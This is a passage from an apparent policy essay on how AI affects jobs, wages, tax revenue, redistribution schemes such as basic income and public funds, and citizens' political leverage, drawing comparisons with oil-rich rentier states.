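### How fast AI improved over the same period

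AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on employment. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

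METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast in the latest year as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At the earlier pace, that progress would have taken about two years. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

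Over roughly the same year, the gap for young workers in the ADP data widened from 15 to 19 per cent. The two measures have different units, but a doubling in the pace of AI progress clearly did not produce anything like a doubling in job losses.

### Why AI can improve faster than jobs change

Firms take time to reorganise work around AI. Studies cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that close to half of American workers use AI, but a claims handler who drafts letters with a chatbot still has a full-time job. To replace the handler, an insurer has to connect the AI to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and perhaps renegotiate contracts. Firms usually find it easier to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss people, which may be why the first effects appear in hiring. Some firms may also hire less because they expect AI to do the work later, in which case employment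 would be affected before the work is automated.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do also limit what it adds. Suppose a software team spends half its time writing code and the other half deciding what to build, testing it and talking to customers. If AI made coding instant and nothing else any faster, the team could at most double its output. Kwa, a METR researcher, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's engineers, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion and its assumptions. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Most workplaces are less suited to AI than an AI company, where much of the work is code and the staff know the models unusually well.

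Another explanation concerns how firms organise work. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's research institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economists and AI developers have paid too much attention to what a single AI agent can do. Economic output comes from competing organisations, so whether AI transforms the economy depends on both agents' competence at individual tasks, such as coding or mathematics, and their coordination, meaning how well they work together.

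For example, an insurer might have a thousand AI agents that are each excellent at judging claims. Somebody still has to divide up the work, notice when two agents have paid the same claim, and settle disagreements between the fraud and customer service teams. If the agents cannot do this, the insurer needs human managers and can only use as many agents as those managers can supervise.

Coordination also limits the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more activity itself costs more than buying it from another firm. According to a summary of the essay by Imas, agents that coordinate well enough could let firms grow past this limit and make the economy very different from today's. How it changed would depend on whether AI became "supercompetent", "supercooperative" or both, which the essay equates with artificial superintelligence.

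If this is right, strong scalable automation requires AI agents that can work together, since adding hardware increases output only if the extra agents can coordinate. Sixty thousand AI researchers who repeat each other's experiments produce far less than the same number dividing up the work. Most benchmarks do not yet track coordination, and METR's estimate rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so AI could improve rapidly on such tests while the economy barely changes. For the same reason, an improvement in coordination could change the economy quickly with little prior sign of it in benchmark results.

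Imas and colleagues also expect AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. This could happen as in the example of the worker with 20 machines, whose wage fell from 20 to 1 despite remaining fully employed. So far, however, the ADP data show the opposite pattern, in which employment has weakened for young workers in exposed occupations while base pay has not adjusted. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so they may respond first by hiring less. The prediction may hold only once agents compete directly for whole jobs. Base pay also excludes people who were not hired. Starting salaries in exposed occupations would be a better test, because employers can lower an offer more easily than a salary they already pay.

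### Which indicators would show a shift to strong scalable automation

Unemployment, hiring and wages show whether workers are losing work or pay. They are less useful for distinguishing ordinary displacement from a shift to strong scalable automation, because a severe recession can also raise unemployment and reduce hiring and wages. Labour's share of income and AI's share of output and decisions are more direct evidence of whether the economy still depends on people.

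| Indicator | What it tracks | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Whether people who want work can find it | No clear economy-wide rise due to AI |
| Hiring | Whether employers add or replace staff | Weaker for young workers in exposed occupations, whose employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers since November 2022 |
| Wages | What employers will pay for human work | No adjustment in base pay in the ADP data |
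| Labour share | The fraction of income that pays for work | 53.0% of US output in the third quarter, a record low |
| AI's share of output | How much of production depends on AI | Only rough proxies, such as AI companies' revenue, which is growing several-fold a year |
| AI's share of decisions | How much judgement people hand to AI | No established measure |

Hiring is the most sensitive of these at present, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the ADP figures every month. Employment outside the exposed occupations matters as much. The rest of the American economy has added 4.4 million jobs since April 2023, so a graduate who cannot find office work can still look elsewhere, even if the other job pays less or doesn't use the degree. Under strong scalable automation, hiring would weaken in these other occupations too.

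The labour share is the natural long-run test because, in Restrepo's model, it falls towards zero as computing power grows. The share is 53 per cent, far from zero, and its decline began before the AI boom. Wages can rise while the share falls, so a rapid fall in the share would be more worrying if wages were also falling and output was growing fast.

Revenue gives a rough idea of how quickly AI's share of output is changing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eight-fold a year in early 2026. Revenue probably understates the value of AI, since competition from freely available models keeps prices low. At eight-fold annual growth, an industry with sales equal to 0.1 per cent of national output would have sales equal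 to more than 6 per cent two years later. Few industries sustain such growth for long, but if one did, a government relying on annual statistics would have only two or three readings in which to notice.

AI's share of decisions is the hardest to measure, and it need not change in step with employment. Anthropic's data on how people use Claude show which tasks they hand over, but a person may have Claude write a draft and still decide what to send. Conversely, an insurer could keep all its claims handlers but have them approve whatever the software recommends. Its hiring, wages and labour share would look the same as before.

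## Would policies for displaced workers still share the gains if most work were automated?

The usual policies for displaced workers depend on other jobs being available. Retraining prepares people for the next job, wage insurance tops up its pay, and unemployment benefit gives them an income until they find it.

### Policies that assume another job

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, review the evidence on American retraining and find a mixed record. The best programmes prepare people for an industry with strong local demand for workers, and have raised earnings substantially for years. But the benefits of even useful training seem to fade. People who received training and other help from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, earned more over the following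 decade, but the annual gain shrank towards the end. Hyman, the economist who estimated these gains, suggests that technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If AI could learn a new job in less time than a training course takes, retraining would stop working even while many people still had jobs.

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose authorisation lapsed in 2022, paid workers aged 50 or older half the difference for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $40,000 a year to $32,000 would have received $4,000 a year. Studies in the United States found that eligible workers were more likely to find work and that their long-run earnings did not suffer much, but results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

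The scheme works when a minority of workers lose pay and the rest can cover the cost. In the earlier example with twenty machines, the wage falls from 20 to 1 for everybody. Half the difference is 9.5 per worker, which no tax on a wage of 1 can raise. The money would have to come from the owners of the machines, and the payments would take 45 per cent of the economy's output.

Unemployment benefit would remain useful for longer. In the United States it usually replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and claimants don't have to show that AI cost them the job. The usual objection to extending it is that people search less hard for work. Marinescu and Skandalis found that unemployed people search more and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. That objection matters much less if there are few jobs to find. But after several years it becomes hard to justify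 paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner when neither can work. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Policy Framework for the United States, suggests that long-running benefits should converge on a common floor, which would turn unemployment benefit into a basic income for people without work.

Wage insurance and unemployment benefit also do not cover people who have never had a job. A graduate who has never been hired, for example, has no former wage to insure. Anthropic proposes monthly payments that would cover such people after a period of documented job search.

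Governments could also create jobs themselves. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration and the Civilian Conservation Corps each employed about 3 million Americans, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and older people would suit such a programme better than construction, which now needs more skill and equipment. In a survey of 12,000 Americans on how people should get an income if machines did almost all paid work, 39 per cent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent chose a monthly cash payment. Public jobs could continue even if private employers no longer needed anyone, but the government would have to fund them with something other than taxes on private wages.

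### How much revenue depends on wages

Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings, raise roughly a third of American federal revenue. The individual income tax raises about half, and most of the income it taxes is wages. A shift of income from workers to owners therefore reduces revenue unless the government taxes owners at a similar rate, which it doesn't at present.

Dynan and colleagues estimate how this would affect the federal budget over 30 years. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2026 to 175 per cent, and add four possible effects of AI without changing any tax or spending law.

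| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 136 |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 126 |
| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | About 126 |
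| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

Debt ends up lower than the official projection in all four scenarios. In the fourth, productivity growth rises by twice as much as in the second, but the budget is no better off. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 15 dollars from each extra 100 dollars of capital income, compared with about 26 dollars if the richest fifth received the same money as their usual mix of pay and profit. At the higher rate, debt would fall to 81 per cent of GDP. The difference in tax rates is therefore worth 45 per cent of GDP over three decades.

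The improvement in the budget may also be overstated. In the first scenario, federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP, and 30 points of this come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment rise only with prices, for example, so retired people would fall further behind workers each year. Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable as a share of GDP, and might well do so again.

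Even the fourth scenario is far from full automation, since 94 per cent of workers still have jobs. Output ends up 35 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. If workers would otherwise have received 60 per cent of income and their total pay stayed the same, their share would drop to about 44 per cent. That would be a drastic change, but wages would still provide a large tax base. Under full automation, almost all revenue would have to come from sources other than wages.

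### What governments could tax instead

A consumption tax would reach the owners of machines when they spent their income. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, a consumption tax that firms pay on the value they add at each stage of production and pass on to buyers. The United States is the only one of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a national one. Dynan and colleagues note that a consumption tax could also capture large profits that owners had made before the law changed but hadn't yet spent.

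A tax on what people consume would raise less if much of the economy's output never went to people. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose proposals appear in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), suggest that governments could tax the tokens AI companies sell to people, as long as people do most of the consuming. Tokens are the small units of data that a model processes. If AI systems came to use a large part of the economy's resources, for example to build more computing capacity, a tax on computing hardware might work better. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a hardware tax would distort investment, but think it could be the only way left to raise much revenue.

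Governments could also tax capital more heavily, by raising existing rates on profits and capital gains or by taxing wealth itself. A Californian proposal would take 5 per cent of billionaires' wealth over five years. Dynan and colleagues cite estimates that billionaires there paid about 0.2 per cent of their wealth a year in individual income tax between 2023 and 2025. But higher taxes on capital discourage investment, and owners can move much of their capital to countries that tax it less.

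Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. Barnett's argument about wages suggests that land would also become more valuable as machines multiplied. But if land received 10 per cent of national income, as in Barnett's example, a tax that took all land rent would raise only that 10 per cent. This would pay for a good deal of government, but not for most people's living costs as well.

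Some taxes are meant mainly to change what firms do. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but other firms lose much of what those workers would have spent. Every firm therefore automates more than is best even for firms' combined profits. A tax on automation corrects this. Retraining and employee shareholding help a little, but basic income and a tax on capital income don't, because they leave each firm's incentive to automate unchanged. The result depends on lost wages reducing total demand. It also concerns the pace of automation, so a government that adopted the tax would still have to decide how to share the gains.

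### Cash, shares or a public fund

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main ways of sharing income after AGI. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives people assets, such as shares, and lets them live off the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and either pays out the returns, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does.

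Suppose ten people live in an economy where machines produce an income of 100 and one person owns all the machines. If the state takes 40 per cent of the income and divides it equally among all ten, the owner ends up with 64 and the others receive 4 each. Incomes would be the same if the state instead gave each of the other nine people 4 per cent of the machines. But if the machines' income doubled, those nine would automatically receive 8 each as shareholders, whereas a cash payment fixed by law at 4 would stay at 4 until parliament raised it.

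The standard objection to basic income is its cost. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying every American 15,000 dollars a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost over 5 trillion dollars. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. But if output grew by 18 per cent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the cost of a fixed payment as a share of output would halve about every four years. Recipients, however, would fall behind everyone else at the same rate.

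Public ownership has some practical advantages over taxing profits. Companies try hard to reduce their tax bills because this leaves more for shareholders, and a state that held shares would benefit from those efforts. Dynan and colleagues also expect a public shareholding to be harder to abolish than a tax, since a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate. But the state has to pay for the shares, and if it borrows to buy them, it is betting that they will earn more than the interest on the debt. The public could also miss much of the gain if AI companies grew very valuable before selling shares on a stock exchange.

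People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, so it is less obvious that the state should buy them on their behalf. Trammell and Ho reply that many people would save too little or invest badly, and that spreading ownership may protect even those who own nothing. Their argument is about power as well as income, because the three policies differ in who controls the assets.

### How redistribution works at different stages of automation

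Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare these policies in a single model:

*Y = F(K, G(H, AI))*

Economic output requires physical capital, including chips and robots, and human thinking, AI software, or both to direct it. In the first stage of automation, people use AI as a tool. In the second, AI does some essential tasks alone, and in the third, it can do all of them.

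During the first two stages, human work is the bottleneck. Software improves rapidly but is of limited use without people, so in the long run people keep a stable share of income while software's share falls towards zero. In the third stage, people's share also falls towards zero. Software's share may rise sharply for a while, but it ends up near zero because owners can copy software onto any suitable machine, while the number of machines is limited. Almost all income then goes to the owners of hardware and other physical capital.

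An equal cash payment by itself leaves the absolute gaps between people's incomes unchanged, so a basic income reduces them only if richer people pay more towards it. The model gives these results for three ways of sharing income:

| Policy | At first | Long run, if some essential tasks still need people | Long run, if AI can do every essential task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds a basic income | Reduces income inequality | Reduces it, if the payment rises with capital income | Reduces it in line with the tax rate, if the payment rises with capital income |
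| Universal basic capital | Reduces inequality of wealth and income | Reduces both | Determines how equal incomes are |
| Token tax that funds a basic income | May reduce income inequality more than a capital tax | Loses its effect | Loses its effect |

A token tax works well at first because ownership of AI companies is even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. It eventually fails because it taxes software, whose share of income disappears. It is therefore reasonable during a period of displacement, but governments should not rely on it under strong scalable automation.

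Growiec and colleagues favour either basic capital or a basic income that is funded by a capital tax and rises with capital income. The two can produce identical incomes, as in the example with ten people. They expect basic capital to last longer, because under a capital tax the owners still have reason to hide their wealth, move it abroad or lobby for smaller increases in the payment. But people could not be allowed to sell or accumulate basic capital, or ownership would become concentrated again.

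The model is of little use for estimating how much these policies would reduce investment, because it doesn't specify how people save. It also assumes that owners' incomes roughly follow what their assets contribute to output. If a few companies could charge far more than the cost of running their AI models, a large share of income might continue to go to software, and a token tax would stay useful for longer.

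### The main proposals of 2026

Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, has three tiers based on how high unemployment rises. The company sells AI, so it has an interest in which taxes and rules governments choose, although it says it is willing to pay more.

For the first tier of its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which unemployment is about 5 per cent, Anthropic proposes wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them. The federal government has begun to open investment accounts for children at birth, and Anthropic wants to expand these, eventually to all working-age adults. The accounts can hold only index funds at present, according to the paper, and Anthropic wants to let them hold shares in AI companies too. It puts the accounts in the first tier because they take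 many years to grow, and admits that they would do little for anyone who lost a job soon.

If unemployment reached about 10 per cent, the government would extend unemployment benefit automatically and help people in the hardest-hit industries. Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm. For the third tier, when unemployment exceeds any historical peak, Anthropic lists possible measures such as basic income, sovereign wealth funds, and taxes on consumption, capital gains and AI use, but does not endorse any of them.

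Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by strengthening the link between having a job and having an income. It expects to phase out some tools from the earlier tiers if the third tier arrives. A tax credit for keeping staff, for instance, gives people time to adapt if other work is coming, but if it isn't, the credit spends public money on jobs that would otherwise disappear and does nothing for people who don't have those jobs.

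A House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax large AI companies to create jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The companies would pay the greater of 2 per cent of the value of their tokens and 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliated companies. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less and increase as it rises above that.

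The bill is not meant to fund a basic income, and its starting rates could not do so. At 3 per cent, AI companies would need revenue of about 167 trillion dollars a year, several times the output of the American economy, to pay for the 5-trillion-dollar scheme that Dynan and colleagues describe.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would be far larger. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans a stake in those companies through shares. The fund would grow with the companies without further legislation. But if Growiec and colleagues are right that income ends up with the owners of hardware, shares in three AI developers would be the wrong asset unless those companies also owned enough of the chips and robots. A fund that invested in the whole market would avoid this problem. It would also spare the government from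 defining an AI company, which Dynan and colleagues think would be very difficult.

City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that OpenAI wants governments to rely less on income and payroll taxes and more on taxes on corporations and capital gains, possibly with a tax on automated labour.

Google DeepMind has published two policy comparisons titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay and a research paper. In the essay, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies by how far they would protect people's welfare and give them a say, how feasible they are, and whether they would still work in different economic scenarios. The research paper assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in situations from mild disruption to an economy without human work. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax as the main policy, supported by targeted industrial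 policy.

A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a threshold, and pays less as they earn more. If it guarantees $15,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar of income, someone with no income receives $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives another $10,000, and payments end at an income of $30,000. It costs less than a universal payment while most people still earn well. If their wages collapsed, it would need much more money but no redesign. Multiple agents produced the paper's ranking in an automated evaluation, so it is only as reliable as their judgement.

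### What an unemployment trigger would miss

Both the House bill and Anthropic's tiers tie further action to the unemployment rate. That is a sensible measure of ordinary displacement, because governments publish it every month and most people understand it. But AI could greatly reduce what people earn without putting many of them out of work, and Imas expects it to affect wages before employment. In the example with twenty machines, unemployment stays at zero when the wage collapses, so the tax would stay at its lowest rate while nearly all the income went to the owners of machines.

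The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points while labour force participation falls by 4. If unemployment started at 5 per cent, it would reach 7 per cent, well short of Anthropic's second tier, even though capital owners received all the extra income.

Anthropic recognises that people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse, and advises governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share as well as unemployment. It doesn't say what level of any of these should lead to action. The labour share would be a poor trigger by itself, since wages can rise while it falls. A rule that raised the tax when typical wages and the labour share both fell while output grew would come closer to detecting the problem. Statistical agencies revise those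 figures more often than the unemployment rate, so governments might have to wait several quarters to know whether the rule's conditions had been met. A negative income tax would not need a trigger, because payments would depend on each person's income.

### Whether the welfare state already solves the problem

Matt Bruenig, a welfare policy analyst, argued in *The Argument* in 2026 that the welfare state already solves the problem of supporting people who don't work. Trammell and Ho provide some evidence for this view, although they are less confident about the long run. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old and the disabled. Wealthy taxpayers comply partly because each expects the state to punish anyone who doesn't pay, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this arrangement from lasting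 indefinitely.

Governments already know how to pay millions of people who aren't working, but most of the money and much of the political support come from people who are. Dynan and colleagues observe that Americans regard Social Security and Medicare as something retired people have earned through work, which gives these programmes protection that other benefits lack. A generation that had never worked could not say it had earned benefits this way, although attitudes might change if hardly anyone had a job.

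Trammell and Patel (2025) doubt that transfers alone would be enough. They argue that if machines replace labour, inequality will depend on who owns capital, and ownership is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite Trammell and Patel's figures for the Gini coefficient in the United States, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel also point out that private firms, in which most people cannot invest, held 19 per cent of American corporate capital at the time of writing, up from 8 per cent in 2000. They believe that only redistributing capital itself would keep economic power widely spread.

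They could be wrong about how far this will go. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed in 2019 that capital's share of income might settle well below 100 per cent even with nearly complete automation, leaving wages as a substantial source of income and tax. Taxing capital may also be easier than it sounds. Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, calculates that American taxes already reach about 60 per cent of the economic income of the richest 0.1 per cent, and recommends higher rates instead of a new kind of tax.

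Bruenig's case is therefore stronger on how to pay people than on where the money would come from. Capital taxes could fund a welfare state as well as wage taxes do, but only if governments could collect them. Trammell and Patel expect this to require international cooperation, because capital moves between countries far more easily than workers do. If one country taxes data centres heavily, companies may build the next ones elsewhere.

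### Countries that own little AI

Even perfect cooperation among the countries that own AI would help other countries only if it included payments to them. Suppose a country earns much of its income from call centres, and foreign clients replace them with AI that runs abroad. The country loses the wages and the taxes on them. The gains go to the clients and to the owners of the AI and its hardware, whom the country's government cannot easily tax. In a presentation to the Bank of England, Korinek says the challenge is most severe in the global distribution of income.

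Growiec and colleagues include foreign ownership in their model. They find that profits going to foreigners have the same effect on inequality within a country as profits going to AI systems that own assets, since the population receives neither. Incomes inside such a country could even become more equal as the foreign-owned part of the economy grew, because nobody at home would share in the growth.

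A country that buys AI services could still tax their use within its borders. The tax expert David Gamage proposes allocating business taxes by where a company's customers are, and Garman suggests that firms contribute shares to a public fund in proportion to their domestic sales. Either method would give companies less reason to move their headquarters or data centres. But the tax would raise little in a country whose people had lost their incomes and could no longer afford much.

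The main American proposals would spend the money in the United States. Sanders's fund would give shares to Americans, the House bill would create American jobs, and Anthropic's three tiers are for the American government, though the company says the principles are meant to apply globally. A world basic income would need an institution that could tax the owners of AI in one country and pay people in another. It would also need a way to reach those people, and according to International Labour Organization figures that Anthropic cites, only 52 per cent of the world's population has any form of social protection.

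Without such an institution, a government could buy shares in foreign AI and hardware companies while its people still earn taxable wages. Trammell and Ho note that a sovereign wealth fund receives dividends wherever a company operates or moves to, so the fund would keep earning income after the local jobs had gone, as long as the companies' home countries respected foreign shareholders' rights. Britain could probably afford this, and researchers writing for the Centre for British Progress have proposed an "AI Bond" for a similar purpose. A poor country that depends on call centres would have to find the money in a budget that may not yet cover schools and hospitals.

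## Do citizens keep political power when their work is no longer needed?

A basic income lasts only as long as a government keeps paying it, and a shareholding has value only while courts enforce the owner's rights. Citizens can defend both with their votes. They also have labour leverage, the power people have because others need their work. Workers can strike, taxpayers can withhold money and conscripts can refuse to fight. If machines did the work, generated the state's revenue and fought its wars, citizens might keep the vote but would have much less to defend it with. This worry about how power is divided among people arises even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want.

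### Why elites gave up power

In 1914 about a fifth of independent states held competitive elections in which all men could vote (Boix 2023, *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*). By the early 2000s about 60 per cent of states were democracies. People who hold power rarely give it away, so something must have made sharing it worthwhile. *Tearing at the Seams?* (Von Knebel 2026) reviews the explanations and concludes that democracy owes more to what elites needed from ordinary people than to progress towards justice.

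Elites needed money and soldiers from citizens, and they needed peace at home. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) draws on studies of early modern England and France, including Charles Tilly's, which argue that people demanded representation when monarchs tried to tax them. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and von Knebel interprets the vote partly as compensation for risking one's life. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote to head off unrest. Earl Grey, whose government reformed British elections in 1832, reportedly wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

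Boix adds that the kind of worker employers need also matters. The early British factories needed enormous numbers of people, but mostly for work that almost anyone could do. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in 1800 to 45 per cent by 1845, and universal suffrage remained out of the question. In the twentieth century, assembly lines and large corporations needed people who could read instructions, repair machines and keep records. Wages rose and incomes became more equal, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters. Public schools and hospitals also benefited employers by giving them better workers. Workers therefore had leverage only when they were hard to replace as well as employed.

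Historians can't rerun these events to test the explanations, and some of the explanations are weaker than they seem. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. The benefits of educating workers took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to pay for that education. The argument about taxes may not apply everywhere. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

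Even so, full automation would weaken all of these motives at once. A government could tax a few companies instead of millions of wages, autonomous weapons could replace conscripts, and nobody would need schools to supply workers. Owners might also have more to lose from democracy, because citizens without wages would have reason to demand a larger share of the owners' income, and taking it would no longer discourage anyone from working. These changes would remove some of the reasons elites have had to tolerate elections, although they would not force a government to abolish them.

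### When owners would agree to share

A simple model shows how much leverage citizens would need. Suppose a small group owns the machines and controls the government, and everyone else demands a yearly transfer *T*. If the owners refuse, there is a chance *p* of a general strike, which would stop a share *s* of total output *Y*. The owners concede when the transfer costs less than the output they expect to lose:

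*T < p × s × Y*

| Stage | Output (*Y*) | Chance of a strike (*p*) | Share of output it stops (*s*) | Expected loss | Demand (*T*) | Owners' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 30 | 20 | Concede |
| Work nearly irrelevant | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 | 20 | Refuse |
| Work slightly more important | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25 | 20 | Concede |

In the richer economy, there is so much output to lose that a strike needs to stop only 4 per cent of it to make refusal as costly as the transfer. The transfer has also fallen from 20 per cent of output to 2 per cent, so modest goodwill might be enough to secure it without any threat. Boix makes a similar point about taxes in general, arguing that growth gives people less reason to resist redistribution because extra income matters less to them as they get richer.

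However, a transfer of 20 only maintains the old standard of living. If citizens wanted the same fifth of output as before, *T* would be 200, and a strike would have to stop at least 40 per cent of output. Citizens with little leverage might therefore stay comfortable while falling further behind the owners, who could use the difference to buy political influence.

Workers can also keep their leverage when their wages fall. In the earlier example with 20 machines, the wage fell from 20 to 1 when machines could do 96 per cent of tasks. But output still required every task, so a strike by the whole workforce would have stopped all output, and a strike by half would have cut it from 21 to 12.5. A complete strike would do little damage only under full automation, when it would reduce output from 21 to 20. Workers could therefore be poor but still powerful for a time, provided they can organise.

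Conversely, unemployment could be low while workers have almost no leverage. The economy can grow without the hospitality and craft jobs that may survive in Restrepo's model, so a strike by everyone in those jobs would inconvenience people but stop little production.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. People are less likely to strike if they expect it to fail, so *p* would probably fall along with *s*, and automated surveillance and policing could lower *p* further. But owners are rarely united, and rival parties may offer voters a transfer to win an election, even if no strike is possible. And in an existing democracy, the transfer is already in place, so its opponents would have to repeal it.

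Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that AI companies could "launch the equivalent of national strikes on countries" by withdrawing services those countries had come to depend on. A government that had replaced its tax officials and hospital administrators with a foreign company's AI would find it hard to refuse that company a tax cut. The threat would be much weaker if anyone could run equally capable AI cheaply, which Carvalho considers possible but far from certain.

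### The comparison with oil states

Some countries already have governments that can fund themselves with income from a resource instead of taxes on their people's work. These are called rentier states. In Hazem Beblawi's definition, quoted by Ross, "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while the majority distribute or spend it. A government that lived on taxes from a handful of AI companies would be in much the same position. Better schools would no longer bring in more revenue, so ministers who cared only about revenue would stop paying for them.

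Citizens would in some ways be in a worse position than those of an oil state. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to invest in other industries and the people who work in them. Oil states also need clerks, doctors and police officers, all of whom AI and robots might replace.

Oil seems to harm democracy, though researchers have argued about this for decades. Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, allowing for income, religion and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil.

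Ross then tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue by taxing people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. But the effect of taxes disappeared within two or three years, so it is weak evidence for a lasting bargain between taxpayers and rulers. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, and this spending was linked, though not strongly, to less democracy.

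Exports of food and other farm products did not harm democracy as oil exports did. This fits the labour-leverage argument, because farming employs far more people than oil does. But farm income also goes mostly to private owners, while much oil income goes straight to the government. The comparison can't show which difference protects democracy.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries miss lasting differences among them. A country with a long history of weak government may fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic, in which case oil did not cause its lack of democracy. Using data going back to 1800, they compared countries with their own past and found no evidence that oil or minerals held back democracy. Ross had tried a version of that comparison in his 2001 paper and reported in a footnote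 that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used Haber and Menaldo's data to show that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. They also found this effect when they compared countries with their own past.

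They also criticised Haber and Menaldo's study of 53 resource-reliant countries, of which only eight showed signs of a resource curse. Most of the 53 had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had made much more progress. Looking only at the 53 misses this difference.

Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and rulers could use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. If this is right, the danger comes less from having a valuable resource than from the government being able to collect the income without needing its citizens.

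Later research mostly supports the link. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil does more than trivial harm to democracy. No country with a high income from oil and gas had become a lasting democracy since 1960. But researchers disagree about the mechanism, and there are regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes work by Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

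### What oil can and can't predict about AI

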